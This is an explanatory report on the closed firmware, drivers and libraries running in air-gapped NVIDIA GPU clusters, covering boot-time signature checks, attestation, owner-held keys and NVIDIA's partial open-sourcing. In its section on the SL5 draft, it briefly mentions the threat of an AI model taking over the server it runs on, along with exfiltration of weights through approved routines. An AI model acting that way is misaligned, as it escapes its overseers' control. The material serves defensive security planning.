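# Closed-source drivers, firmware and vendor binaries in isolated accelerator clusters

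## The code an accelerator server runs that its owner cannot read

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, and the most widely used kind is NVIDIA's graphics processing unit (GPU). Companies and governments join thousands of accelerators into clusters to train and run AI models. Some cut their clusters off from every outside network to protect valuable data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Everything that enters such an isolated, or air-gapped, cluster comes on checked storage media or through a one-way data link.

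Servers in an isolated cluster still run a lot of software that their owner did not write. Much of it is firmware, which runs on a device's small processors, below the operating system. Manufacturers deliver most of it as binaries, which are machine code supplied without the source code. The owner can copy, measure and run a binary, but learning what it does takes specialist work.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes draft rules for AI labs that expect attacks by the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion for one operation. The rules forbid any connection to external networks and require accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Even a cluster designed to resist state attackers therefore runs the manufacturer's code, and its owner needs some reason to trust that code.

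### From power-on to a training job

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 firmware components, each with its own version number. Some run on parts from other makers, including Broadcom, Intel, Micron and the power-supply company Delta.

When the power supplies receive current, a small security chip called an external root of trust checks the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC), which then starts before the main processor. The BMC is a separate computer on the server board with its own network connection, through which administrators can restart the machine or replace its firmware while the operating system is down. It also controls power and cooling, and NVIDIA's BMC fixes for the DGX B300 include one for fan speeds that dropped unexpectedly and one for shutdowns caused by wrong temperature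 thresholds. A second such controller, the HMC, manages the tray that holds the GPUs.

The system firmware, or SBIOS, prepares the main processor and memory and then starts the operating system. It runs before any security software and can write anywhere in memory. NVIDIA does not say in its guide who wrote the BMC or SBIOS code. Server makers commonly license both from specialist firmware companies, so the company named on the package may not have written the code.

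Each GPU starts from its own boot firmware, the VBIOS, under a security processor that checks signatures. The network interface cards (NICs) start too, and some of them are computers themselves. One NVIDIA BlueField-3 model has 16 Arm cores, 32 GB of memory and its own BMC. Like most such devices, NICs use direct memory access, reading and writing the server's memory without going through the main processor. NIC firmware therefore runs on a device that connects the server's memory to the network.

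Linux, whose source anyone can read, then starts and loads NVIDIA's kernel modules, the part of the GPU driver that runs inside the operating system with full privileges. NVIDIA ships five modules, in an open and a proprietary version. It began opening their source in 2022 and, as a result, now supports Blackwell and later GPUs only with the open version. The B300 is a Blackwell machine, so its owner can read the modules' source.

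The readable modules load closed firmware into each GPU early on. It runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which takes over initialization and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the CPU. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* documentation describes this as the default on every GPU that has a GSP. The driver's resource manager is now split between the host and the GSP. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, the firmware images totaled 62 MB when NVIDIA added them to Linux's shared firmware collection.

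When a training job starts, it loads the user-space driver, libcuda, into its own process, and then loads several libraries. The CUDA runtime launches programs on the GPU, cuBLAS multiplies matrices, cuDNN supplies neural-network operations such as attention, and NCCL moves data between GPUs. NVIDIA's user-space driver components are the same whichever kernel modules the owner picks, so they stayed closed when NVIDIA opened the kernel modules. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), which covers the CUDA Toolkit and the driver, forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any portion of them. The Linux distribution Debian keeps its CUDA package outside its free-software archive and notes that the binaries come without source and that nobody may modify them.

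But some of the libraries are available wholly or partly as source code. An owner can compile NVIDIA's *NCCL* from source, although doing so requires the CUDA Toolkit, including NVIDIA's compiler, so even an owner who has read all the source depends on a closed program to turn it into machine code. NVIDIA also publishes CUTLASS, a set of templates with which programmers can write their own matrix multiplication. It has released cuDNN's programming interface, the cuDNN frontend, under the permissive MIT licence, along with a growing number of GPU routines, but the frontend still needs the closed cuDNN library.

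This also applies to GPU servers that other companies sell. For its UCS C880A M8, Cisco lists its own BMC firmware at the bottom of the stack, with NVIDIA's driver, CUDA, NCCL and ConnectX-8 network firmware above it.

| Component | Maker | Where it runs | What it can reach | Update route | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC and HMC firmware | NVIDIA package; authors not named | Management controllers | Power, cooling, management network, firmware of other parts | Firmware package, through the BMC or from the host | None listed in NVIDIA's guide |
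| System firmware (SBIOS) | NVIDIA package; authors not named | Main processor, before the operating system | All host memory and devices | Firmware package | None listed in NVIDIA's guide |
| GPU boot firmware (VBIOS) | NVIDIA | GPU | GPU memory and settings | Firmware package | No |
| GSP firmware | NVIDIA | GSP, on the GPU | GPU memory; host memory by direct access | Arrives with the driver | No |
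| NIC firmware (ConnectX-8, BlueField-3) | NVIDIA | Network card | Network; host and GPU memory by direct access | Firmware package | No |
| NVSwitch firmware | NVIDIA | Switch chips between GPUs | Traffic between GPUs | Firmware package | No |
| PCIe switches, drives, power supplies | Broadcom, Micron, Delta and others | The part itself | Data passing through it, or electrical power | Firmware package | None listed in NVIDIA's guide |
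| Kernel modules | NVIDIA | Linux kernel | All host memory, all GPUs | Driver package | Yes |
| User-space driver (libcuda) | NVIDIA | Inside each application | The application's memory and its GPU memory | Driver package | No |
| CUDA runtime, cuBLAS | NVIDIA | Inside each application, and on the GPU | Same as libcuda | CUDA Toolkit | No |
| cuDNN | NVIDIA | Inside each application, and on the GPU | Same as libcuda | Separate library package | In part |
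| NCCL | NVIDIA | Inside each application, and on the GPU | Same as libcuda, plus the cluster network | Package, or build from source | Yes |

One component can also gain the access listed in another's row. A BMC that can replace the system firmware can access everything the system firmware can, which is all of host memory.

### What isolation changes

Cutting the outside connection prevents attackers who scan the internet from finding an exposed management port. It also stops software from updating itself and keeps telemetry, the usage data that many products report to their makers, from leaving the cluster. Any hidden code in a driver could not send data out or receive commands from outside.

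The owner of an isolated cluster also loses some protection. NVIDIA's GPUs can produce an attestation report, a signed statement of which firmware and settings they are running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how a computer checks such a report from an H100 GPU. The computer asks one NVIDIA service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates involved and fetches the list of correct firmware hashes from another, but neither request works from an isolated cluster.

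To update firmware in an isolated cluster, an administrator downloads the packages from NVIDIA's support portal on a connected machine and carries them in by hand. Updating one DGX B300 from the previous release takes about 1 hour 49 minutes for the motherboard tray if the components update one after another, or 35 minutes in parallel, plus 11 minutes for the GPU tray. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, after some of these updates someone must cut mains power to the whole server, either by unplugging the power supplies or through a controllable power strip. The version numbers, 26.07.1 and then 26.08.1, suggest monthly releases. Every server of one model takes the same package, so a single bad file that passes the checkpoint can reach all of them.

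Network rules also do not remove anything that was in the hardware on delivery. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism.

Isolation therefore protects better against theft than against sabotage. Stolen data has to leave the cluster, and an isolated cluster has few ways out. Code that corrupts a calculation, or stops the fans on a set date, needs no outside connection because the server's clock or the data it processes can trigger it. Results still have to leave the cluster at some point, so Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on how fast data can flow out of the enclaves that hold model weights.

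### Four different worries

People who distrust closed code often have different things in mind, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Malicious code is code that somebody planted on purpose. That person might be an employee of the manufacturer, or an intruder in its build system or at one of its suppliers. The code behaves normally until something triggers it, so testing tends to miss it.

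Some of this code is known to contain accidental flaws. NVIDIA included security fixes for the GPU tray in its August 2026 release for the DGX B300. The wrong temperature thresholds mentioned above shut servers down with no attacker present. The owner bears the legal risk, because NVIDIA supplies the CUDA software "with all faults" and caps its total liability at ten dollars. An attacker can also use a flaw without having planted it.

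A vendor can also stop maintaining its code. NVIDIA's licence lets the company decide whether to provide updates. Its proprietary kernel modules now support only GPUs from the Turing generation onward, which excludes the V100, a data-centre card from the generation before Turing. Ferreira (2026), in *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*, reported an unofficial driver that supports the V100 and raises its memory bandwidth by 26%. Outsiders can sometimes support hardware that a manufacturer has dropped, but an owner can hardly plan on it.

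A government could require even an honest and competent manufacturer to withhold updates from some customers, or to sign an update that harms them. The CUDA licence already puts the software under United States export law, and it lets NVIDIA end the agreement if it decides to stop providing the software in a country. The customer must then stop using the software and destroy all copies. In an isolated cluster the installed copy would keep running, so that clause has only legal force. A harmful update with a genuine signature would be a technical problem, and harder to deal with.

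An owner who installs each update promptly gets the vendor's fixes, along with any malicious code or code the vendor was compelled to add. Stopping updates keeps out such code in future releases but leaves every flaw in the current one unfixed.

### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

A hash is a fixed-length number that a program computes from every byte of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, it is written as 64 characters. Changing one byte of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. For example, the Python package index publishes a hash for each file of version 1.25.0 of the cuDNN frontend. The hash of the file for Python 3.12 on ordinary 64-bit Linux servers begins 9a94a72d and ends 8c9e7a83. An owner who carries this 3.4 MB file into an isolated cluster can recompute the hash there and compare it with the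 published one. If they match, the file did not change on the way. But an intruder who replaced the file on the website could have replaced the published hash too.

A digital signature closes that gap. The maker holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose a file's hash is 4. The maker raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key by raising 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the calculation still gives 4, so the check fails. A forger would have to work out the private key. That is easy here because 33 is 3 times 11, but real RSA uses numbers hundreds of digits long,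 which no known method can factor on today's computers.

A certificate shows whose public key it is. It is a short document that ties the key to a name, signed with somebody else's key. That second key may have its own certificate, and so on, forming a certificate chain. For the H100, Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates, from the one for the key that signs attestation reports up to NVIDIA's root certificate. A chain can include keys from more than one company. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* reports that the company added a Microsoft key to the set that governs which operating systems may start, and signed that key with its own. An owner who relies on NVIDIA's key there therefore also relies on Microsoft's.

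No higher key signs the root certificate at the end of the chain, so the checking computer must already hold a genuine copy. Gu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA's checking software discards the root certificate that the GPU driver supplies and uses a local one instead, in case an attacker controls the driver.

The chain begins in hardware with the root of trust, which is unchangeable code or a dedicated chip that makes the first check. All later checks depend on it. NVIDIA (2025) distinguishes an internal root of trust from an external one, and on the H100 the external one is a controller made by another company, Microchip. Root-of-trust firmware is small. For one of its switch trays, NVIDIA lists a 225 KB firmware package for the root of trust and a 65 MB package for the BMC, which is nearly 300 times as large.

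A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved exactly these bytes, but it is not evidence that the code is good. NVIDIA signed its flawed releases as well as the repaired ones, and a release that a government had ordered would carry its signature too.

### Four views

People who run such clusters or write rules for them disagree about what, if anything, an owner should ask for beyond the manufacturer's signature. Some think the signature is enough. They argue that the owner already depends on the manufacturer for the chip itself, so it makes sense to ensure that only the manufacturer's code runs.

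Others hold that owners must be able to read the source and build the binary from it themselves. They argue that a signature identifies who is responsible for the code, but only the source shows what the code will do.

A more practical camp points out that specialists regularly find flaws in binaries without access to the source code. This camp argues that if enough capable outsiders examine the code everyone runs, an owner can rely on their findings and the resulting fixes.

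The last view assumes that the code may do anything its access allows. The owner should therefore focus on limiting that access, by restricting which memory a device can touch, which networks it can reach and how much data can leave.

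## The view that the manufacturer's signature is enough

People who rely on the manufacturer's signature argue that the owner already depends on the manufacturer for the chip itself. Since no customer can check what every circuit in an NVIDIA H100 does, they see little to gain from distrusting firmware from the same company.

Supporters of this view also argue that only the manufacturer can test and repair the firmware properly. Much of the firmware works by writing to registers, the storage locations through which software controls a chip. NVIDIA keeps the register specifications private, and Gu and colleagues found only a limited number of these registers mentioned in its open-source code. NVIDIA's engineers have both the specifications and the source, so they can tell a fault from intended behavior. This advantage is real, but NVIDIA creates part of it, because the H100 rejects firmware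 from anyone else and an outsider who wrote a correct repair could not install it.

NVIDIA has added protections to its data-centre GPUs over several generations. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, traces them back to the V100, which authenticated its boot firmware. On the T4, NVIDIA also encrypted the firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws. Ampere servers gained a separate controller that checks whether a firmware version is still valid, which lets NVIDIA withdraw a version. The H100 added confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU encrypts data entering and leaving it and blocks the server's administrators from its protected memory.

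In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) cite the adage "trust but verify". The signature check ensures that the GPU runs only NVIDIA's firmware, but they concede that at this stage the owner is still trusting the hardware vendors to behave well. They offer attestation as the way to confirm that the vendors do.

### The signing rules in the SL5 draft

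The draft SL5 standard adopts much of this reasoning. Thiergart and colleagues based it on NIST SP 800-53, a United States government catalogue of security controls. Their version of control SI-7(10) requires accelerators in the enclaves that hold model weights to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The accelerators must check signatures with keys that the manufacturer embedded in the hardware, and must reject any other firmware even if an attacker controls the whole server.

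Thiergart and colleagues' reason is that firmware implements every other protection. An intruder with administrator rights on a server whose GPUs accept any firmware could load a version that opens the GPU's memory to the server, switches off encryption and still produces clean attestation reports. If the GPU accepts only the manufacturer's firmware, the intruder would need the manufacturer's private key or a flaw in the signature check. A malicious employee would face the same obstacle, as would an AI model that had taken over the server it runs on, a threat the draft names but mostly leaves to later versions.

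Control SI-7(15) extends signing to all code that runs on these accelerators. That includes "operator binaries", which are compiled routines that each perform one operation in a training or inference job, such as matrix multiplication. AI labs write some of these routines themselves, so the manufacturer's signature cannot cover all of the code. The government catalogue refers to certificates that the organization recognizes and approves, and the draft requires labs to test and sign all code before it enters an enclave. An accelerator that met both controls would have to check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and a signature that the lab accepts on each routine.

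Thiergart and colleagues warn that signing each routine is not enough, because an attacker who controls the server could run approved routines in an unapproved order to move secret data out step by step. They suggest either having the firmware check the sequence of operations, or having the lab merge operations into larger routines and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination.

Current GPUs do not themselves check that anyone has approved the programs they run. In the H100's confidential mode, one of the GPU's processors verifies commands that the driver has signed with a temporary session key, which shows only that the commands came from the right virtual machine. On the newer Blackwell GPUs, according to Thiergart and colleagues, code verification still depends on a protected environment on the server's main processor.

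The draft also relies on manufacturers less than its signing rule suggests. Labs must test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware and block the server's access to their memory. For encrypted links between sites, labs must install two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, in case one supplier's firmware has a flaw. The draft requires no such backup for accelerator firmware, which one company writes and signs.

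### How an H100 starts

Several small processors inside the H100 run firmware, and they start in a fixed order so that each can check the next. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, the order is the external root of trust, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GSP and then the Secure Processor (SEC2). Gu and colleagues attribute this answer to an NVIDIA engineer.

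The external root of trust, on boards that have one, is Microchip's CEC1736 controller. It controls the flash memory that holds the GPU's boot firmware, and it authenticates the FSP's firmware before the FSP runs it. The controller's own firmware also needs updates. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes a server on which such an update failed because Linux, with Secure Boot on, blocked the installer's direct access to the hardware. Dell's remedy is to turn Secure Boot off, so the administrator has to disable the server's signature check on its operating system to update the controller that checks the FSP's firmware.

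The FSP starts from read-only memory inside the GPU, which nobody can change after manufacture. The code there checks the FSP's firmware a second time, so the firmware has to pass checks on two separate chips. Neither Gu and colleagues nor the forum answer identifies the key for either check. The FSP finishes this stage before the driver loads.

From here on, the driver supplies the firmware. It places the GSP's first-stage code, GSP-FMC, in ordinary server memory and sends the FSP a message with the code's address. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the message also contains a SHA-384 hash of the code, an RSA public key and an RSA signature. The FSP checks the signature against that key and hash, and runs the code if the signature is valid.

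The FSP must have some way of recognizing NVIDIA's key, since a forger could send one too, but the kernel documentation does not describe it. NVIDIA programs a hash of the correct public key into fuses on its BlueField network devices, and the H100 may well work the same way.

Once running, GSP-FMC sets aside some GPU memory, copies in the main firmware that manages the chip, called the GSP resource manager (GSP-RM), then verifies and starts it. Gu and colleagues report that this verification is cryptographic but do not say which key it uses. They expand FMC as "First Mutable Code", while the Linux kernel documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller".

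The GSP then starts SEC2, which decrypts and verifies incoming data in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues could not observe this step because it happens entirely inside the chip. The kernel documentation describes one FSP-led start for both Hopper and Blackwell, with no role for SEC2 in launching the GSP, but Gu and colleagues conclude from NVIDIA's driver code that SEC2 can also launch the GSP on Blackwell.

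Once the firmware is loaded, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Replacing the driver does not bypass the checks. According to the kernel documentation, the open-source nova-core driver also has to give the FSP a signed image.

NVIDIA's network cards have a similar check. The company's *Secure Firmware Update* explains that cards from ConnectX-4 onward verify new firmware before activating it, whether it comes from the server, the network or the BMC. These cards also disable the commands that would otherwise let software write anywhere in their flash memory.

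### What an attestation report contains

All these checks happen inside the hardware, where the owner cannot watch them. The same signed firmware can also run with different settings. The FSP lets software change some settings, such as memory error correction and confidential mode, without installing new firmware. An attestation report gives the owner evidence about both the firmware and its settings.

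To obtain a report, a checking program called a verifier sends the GPU a random number. The GPU includes the number in its report, which shows that the report is new and not a copy of one made when the GPU was still in good order.

The H100's report has 64 records. Each holds a hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or part of the configuration, along with its size and the kind of measurement. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. NVIDIA measures only some of the chip's registers, because measuring all registers and memory, and working out the correct value for each, would be impractical.

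The signature on the report depends on a secret fused into the GPU. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different identity key into the fuses of each GPU. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign the report. Different firmware measurements would produce a different attestation key. The GPU uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, and NVIDIA has signed a certificate for the identity key. Software that imitates an H100 therefore fails the check, because it has no fused key with a certificate from NVIDIA.

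Sources differ on which processor does the signing. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to the FSP, while the company's patents assign it to SEC2. According to the forum answer, a partition of the GSP signs the message. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 irrelevant to security because both are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is fair if the whole chip is sound, but anyone judging how well the chip protects its signing key would need to know which processor uses it.

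The verifier then uses the version numbers to find NVIDIA's reference measurements, which are signed lists of correct hashes, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It compares each record with the values the lists allow, and the GPU fails if any record doesn't match.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that a verifier returns, including the outcome of the comparison, the driver and VBIOS versions, and the status of each certificate. The verifier also reports whether secure boot and the GPU's debugging features are enabled. In confidential mode, the GPU runs CUDA programs only after it passes verification.

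NVIDIA describes attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. That description is reasonable for the components attestation measures. A match rules out a counterfeit GPU, firmware altered after NVIDIA signed it, and firmware whose version differs from the one reported.

### What a match leaves open

An owner could easily misread the word "driver" in these results. In another NVIDIA forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the GPU still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel module. The reply explained that the driver measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel module, so the owner has to check it separately, for example through the main processor's own attestation.

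A match also cannot confirm that the vendor "did the right thing", as Nertney and Mandakolathur put it. Attestation shares this limit with the signature, because NVIDIA also publishes the list of correct hashes. If a release contains a flaw or a hidden function, the list will still include its hashes and the GPU will pass attestation.

Gu and colleagues found unexplained readable registers in a genuine H100. They read its 16 MB register space in four-byte steps, once in normal mode and once in confidential mode. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero because the GPU hides most registers from the server, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. They do not show that any of these is dangerous, but they ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why they need to stay accessible, neither of which can be learned from an attestation report.

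They also found a weakness in how the driver communicates with the GSP. The driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable. An attacker who controls the server could change some of that metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The hardware and firmware in this experiment were genuine, so checking the signature would not have alerted the owner.

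Secrecy makes flaws in signed firmware harder for outsiders to find. NVIDIA encrypted the T4's firmware to keep attackers from studying it, but this also kept out honest reviewers. An owner who relies on the signature therefore relies on NVIDIA's testing. The owner also relies on the signature check having no bugs, and such checks have failed on some server management controllers.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode should withstand software attacks, simple physical attacks and attempts to reinstall old software, but not sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service. NVIDIA designed it largely to protect cloud customers from the company that runs the server. The owner of an isolated cluster usually runs the servers as well, so the main benefit there is protection against intruders and disloyal staff. It does not protect the owner against NVIDIA or against sabotage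 that shuts the GPUs down.

### Whether owners can add their own key

The hardware's owner would have more control if the device also required the owner's signature on firmware. *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018) defines the firmware's owner as whoever controls what firmware a device may run, even if somebody else bought the device. By that definition, NVIDIA owns the firmware on every H100. Palmer and colleagues, who worked at IBM, describe ways to share this control. A manufacturer's permanent key could govern one part of the firmware and the customer's key the rest, or a device could require several signatures for critical commands. IBM already made a cryptographic card, the 4767, that several authorities could program and update.

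If a GPU required the owner's signature as well as NVIDIA's, a new NVIDIA release would run only after the owner had approved it. The owner still would not know what the code does. But somebody who stole NVIDIA's signing key could no longer install firmware with that key alone, and an administrator could not install a release before the owner had examined it.

Hillier and Zhang, both of NVIDIA, wrote the Device Ownership Transfer specification for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware designs. They argue that a device's owner needs strong assurance that it runs only firmware the owner has explicitly authorized. Under the specification, the owner installs a public key in the device's root of trust, which then checks the owner's signature in addition to any signature the manufacturer requires.

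The owner can install this key in two ways. A volatile key disappears when the device loses power, so the owner has to supply it again at each start. A locked key survives a power cut, and only someone with a second private key, which the owner also holds, can change or remove it. The owner can also set a minimum firmware version, which prevents anyone from reinstalling an older version with known flaws.

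The scheme has two weak points. Whoever installs a key first becomes the owner, so an attacker who reached the device before the buyer could claim it. Hillier and Zhang accept this to keep the process simple, and rely on attestation reports to show which owner key a device holds. The manufacturer can also remove an owner's keys during repairs by signing a random number that the device generates. Manufacturers may let owners switch this override off, but an owner who did so and then lost the private key could be left with an unusable device.

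Some chip companies are preparing hardware that would let customers co-sign firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) presents an open-source root of trust for data-centre processors, GPUs and drives, from a project founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The CHIPS Alliance specification provides for two signatures, so that the manufacturer can vouch for the firmware and the owner can authorize each update. In *Device Ownership Transfer*, the group says it is implementing both volatile and locked keys. But neither CHIPS Alliance nor Hillier and Zhang name a GPU or network card on sale that lets customers co-sign its firmware.

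NVIDIA currently gives owners only limited control over which signatures its devices accept. On BlueField devices, owners can add their own keys for software that runs on the Arm cores, such as a custom Linux kernel, but the firmware underneath still needs NVIDIA's signature. For its external roots of trust, NVIDIA (2025) supports only attestation certificates that lead back to its own root certificate. An owner can still refuse to bring a release into an isolated cluster, but must enforce that decision at the checkpoint, because a GPU that receives the file anyway will accept it on NVIDIA's signature alone.

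## The view that owners must be able to read the code, and what NVIDIA has opened since 2022

Even if a GPU required the owner's signature as well as NVIDIA's, the owner would be approving files without knowing what they do. People who insist on source code think this is a poor basis for trust and want owners to be able to check the manufacturer's work.

A reviewer looking for sabotage can search the source for code that checks the date, opens a network connection or treats one customer's data differently, and can trace what triggers it. The same search takes much longer in a binary, because the compiler has discarded the comments and usually most of the names.

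Reading the source helps only if the program on the server was built from it. The surest way for owners to know is to compile the program themselves, so supporters of this view want them to have everything needed for a working build. An owner who can build a program can also change it, for example to fix a flaw before the manufacturer does or to remove an unused feature.

Source code also helps owners keep old hardware running. Linux's developers often change the kernel's internal interfaces and do not promise to keep the old ones, so a kernel module that nobody maintains eventually stops working with new kernels. The hardware's owner or a contractor can adapt the module if they have the source; otherwise the owner has to stay on an old kernel.

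When NVIDIA opened its kernel modules in 2022, it wrote that reviews by Linux users would help improve the driver's quality and security. That is part of the case for letting owners read the code. Reviewers can still miss a backdoor disguised as an ordinary mistake, and a driver's source shows only part of what the chip does.

### Nouveau and the signed-firmware obstacle

Independent developers had written an open driver for NVIDIA's GPUs long before 2022. The driver, Nouveau, is part of Linux and dates from about 2009. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, Nouveau's developers had to reverse engineer much of the hardware's internal workings, which left them with code that is hard to maintain.

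Work on Nouveau became harder in 2014, when NVIDIA began selling GPUs that would run certain firmware only if NVIDIA had signed it, including the firmware that controls clock speeds, voltage and fans. Nouveau's developers could write this firmware for older GPUs but had no key to sign it for the new ones. NVIDIA gave them signed files for starting the graphics engines but not for changing the clock speed, so Nouveau could run those GPUs only at the low speed set at power-on. This made the driver useless for heavy computing.

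The signature check that keeps an intruder's firmware off a GPU also kept out firmware that the GPU's owner might have preferred. Anyone could read, change and rebuild Nouveau, but its users still depended on NVIDIA for the signed files that would make it fast.

### From the first open release to the current driver

In May 2022 NVIDIA published the source of its Linux kernel modules with driver series R515. Users can choose the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse, or the GPL, the licence Linux uses, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source.

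NVIDIA considered the open modules ready for production on data-centre GPUs of the Turing and Ampere generations. It called them alpha quality on consumer and workstation GPUs, where users had to enable them with a special setting. NVIDIA's documentation for an early release listed power management and virtual GPU support, which lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU, among the missing features.

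The release also helped Nouveau. NVIDIA said that Nouveau could load the same firmware as NVIDIA's own driver and use it to control clock speeds and temperature. *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, now describes how Nouveau exchanges messages with this firmware and links to NVIDIA's published code for the details. Nouveau's developers can now use the firmware, but they still cannot write their own.

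In 2024 NVIDIA made the open modules the default. Armstrong (2024), in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, announced the change for R560 and reported that applications ran at least as fast as with the closed modules. In the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, an NVIDIA employee explained that the company had been testing three configurations: the closed modules, the closed modules with the GSP doing part of the work, and the open modules. Running every test on all three was expensive, so NVIDIA decided to concentrate on the open modules and encourage customers to use them.

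Some hardware already required the open modules. Besides Blackwell, Armstrong named Grace Hopper, which combines an NVIDIA main processor with a Hopper GPU. According to NVIDIA, some features also require the open modules, including confidential computing and GPUDirect Storage, which moves data directly between drives and GPU memory. An H100 can run on the closed modules, but its confidential mode requires the open ones.

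NVIDIA has also stopped supporting its oldest GPUs. NVIDIA's *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* lists R580 as the last driver series to support Maxwell, Pascal and Volta. Arch Linux's *NVIDIA 590 driver drops Pascal and lower support* explains that the distribution replaced its main NVIDIA packages with the open version when R590 dropped these GPUs.

| GPU generation | Example | Has a GSP | Kernel modules NVIDIA offers |
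|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | V100 | No | Closed only, up to R580 |
| Turing, Ampere, Ada, Hopper | T4, A100, H100 | Yes | Open or closed; open by default since R560 |
| Grace Hopper | GH200 | Yes | Open only |
| Blackwell and later | B300 | Yes | Open only |

NVIDIA's newest driver series is R620. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 620.70.06 Kicks Off New R620 Linux Driver Series* (2026) reported its first release on November 4, 2026, and the changes it listed mostly concern desktop graphics and games. In August, NVIDIA's latest production branch, which it recommends for general use, was R595, according to Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 595.99 Linux Driver Improves Linux 7.0 Compatibility* (2026). R595 still includes both open and closed modules, and NVIDIA's deprecation schedule gives no end date for the closed ones.

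### How NVIDIA could publish the modules

NVIDIA could open the modules because it had moved much of the driver's work into closed firmware. In its 2022 announcement, the company wrote that gradually switching to the GSP over the previous year had made the release possible.

Suppose an administrator wants to lower a GPU's clock speed. A closed NVIDIA library passes the request to the kernel module. In the older design, closed code in the module selects the GPU registers to change and writes to them. In the newer design, the module puts a message into a command queue, an area of memory that it shares with the GSP. The GSP's firmware reads the message, changes the registers and puts its response into a second queue. Someone reading the open module can see what message it sends but not how the firmware carries out the request.

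The website threedots.ovh pointed out in 2022 that this arrangement let NVIDIA keep proprietary code out of the operating system kernel without publishing it. In *Open Source?*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, cypherpunks2 (2025) argued that NVIDIA had made its driver easier to maintain without revealing anything new about how the GPU works. That goes a little too far, because the published code documents the messages between driver and firmware, and Gu and colleagues used it as a guide to the closed parts of the H100. But the most sensitive code, which controls the hardware directly, stayed closed.

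This also explains why the open modules do not work on GPUs older than Turing, the first generation with a GSP. The open modules contain only the code that relies on a GSP, whereas the closed modules can also manage a GPU without one. On an older GPU such as the V100, the main processor has to run the low-level management code, which NVIDIA has not published.

File sizes suggest that the total amount of closed code changed little. Around the release of driver 515.43.04, threedots.ovh found that the core of the closed kernel module was 44 MB, while the core of the open module was 6.3 MB and the GSP firmware it needs was 39 MB. The site gives the version number only for the firmware, but the figures very probably describe the same release, because the open modules had just appeared with R515.

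The open module and the firmware together are therefore about as large as the closed module, and the closed firmware makes up 86% of that total. The comparison is rough because the closed module also contains firmware for other processors on the GPU, and most of the GSP image is data. According to the image's list of contents, executable code for its main task makes up about a quarter of the file. The image also contains signatures for several groups of Turing and Ampere chips, so an owner who changed the code would have no valid signature for the changed version.

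The move still made closed code easier for owners to contain. Code in the kernel can do anything on the server, while code on the GPU has to go through the connection between the GPU and the server, where the server's hardware can restrict which memory it reaches. But owners still can't read most of the code, which now runs on the GPU instead.

### What is still closed

When NVIDIA opened the kernel modules, it left the user-space driver closed. When asked in the forum thread about R560 whether the company would open more of it, the NVIDIA employee was "not aware of any plans" to publish source code for other parts of the driver stack. This was one employee's answer and not a promise, but the user-space driver has stayed closed since. The CUDA libraries that NVIDIA has opened sit above the driver and depend on it. NVIDIA also has not opened the boot firmware, the GSP firmware, the firmware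 of the GPU's security processors, the CUDA runtime, cuBLAS, the compiler for GPU programs or the library behind its monitoring tools.

The open module sits between libcuda and the GSP firmware. A reviewer can learn from its source which parts of the server's memory it lets the GPU access, how it keeps one program's GPU memory separate from another's, and which commands it sends to the GSP. A fault in this code could give an ordinary program control of the whole server.

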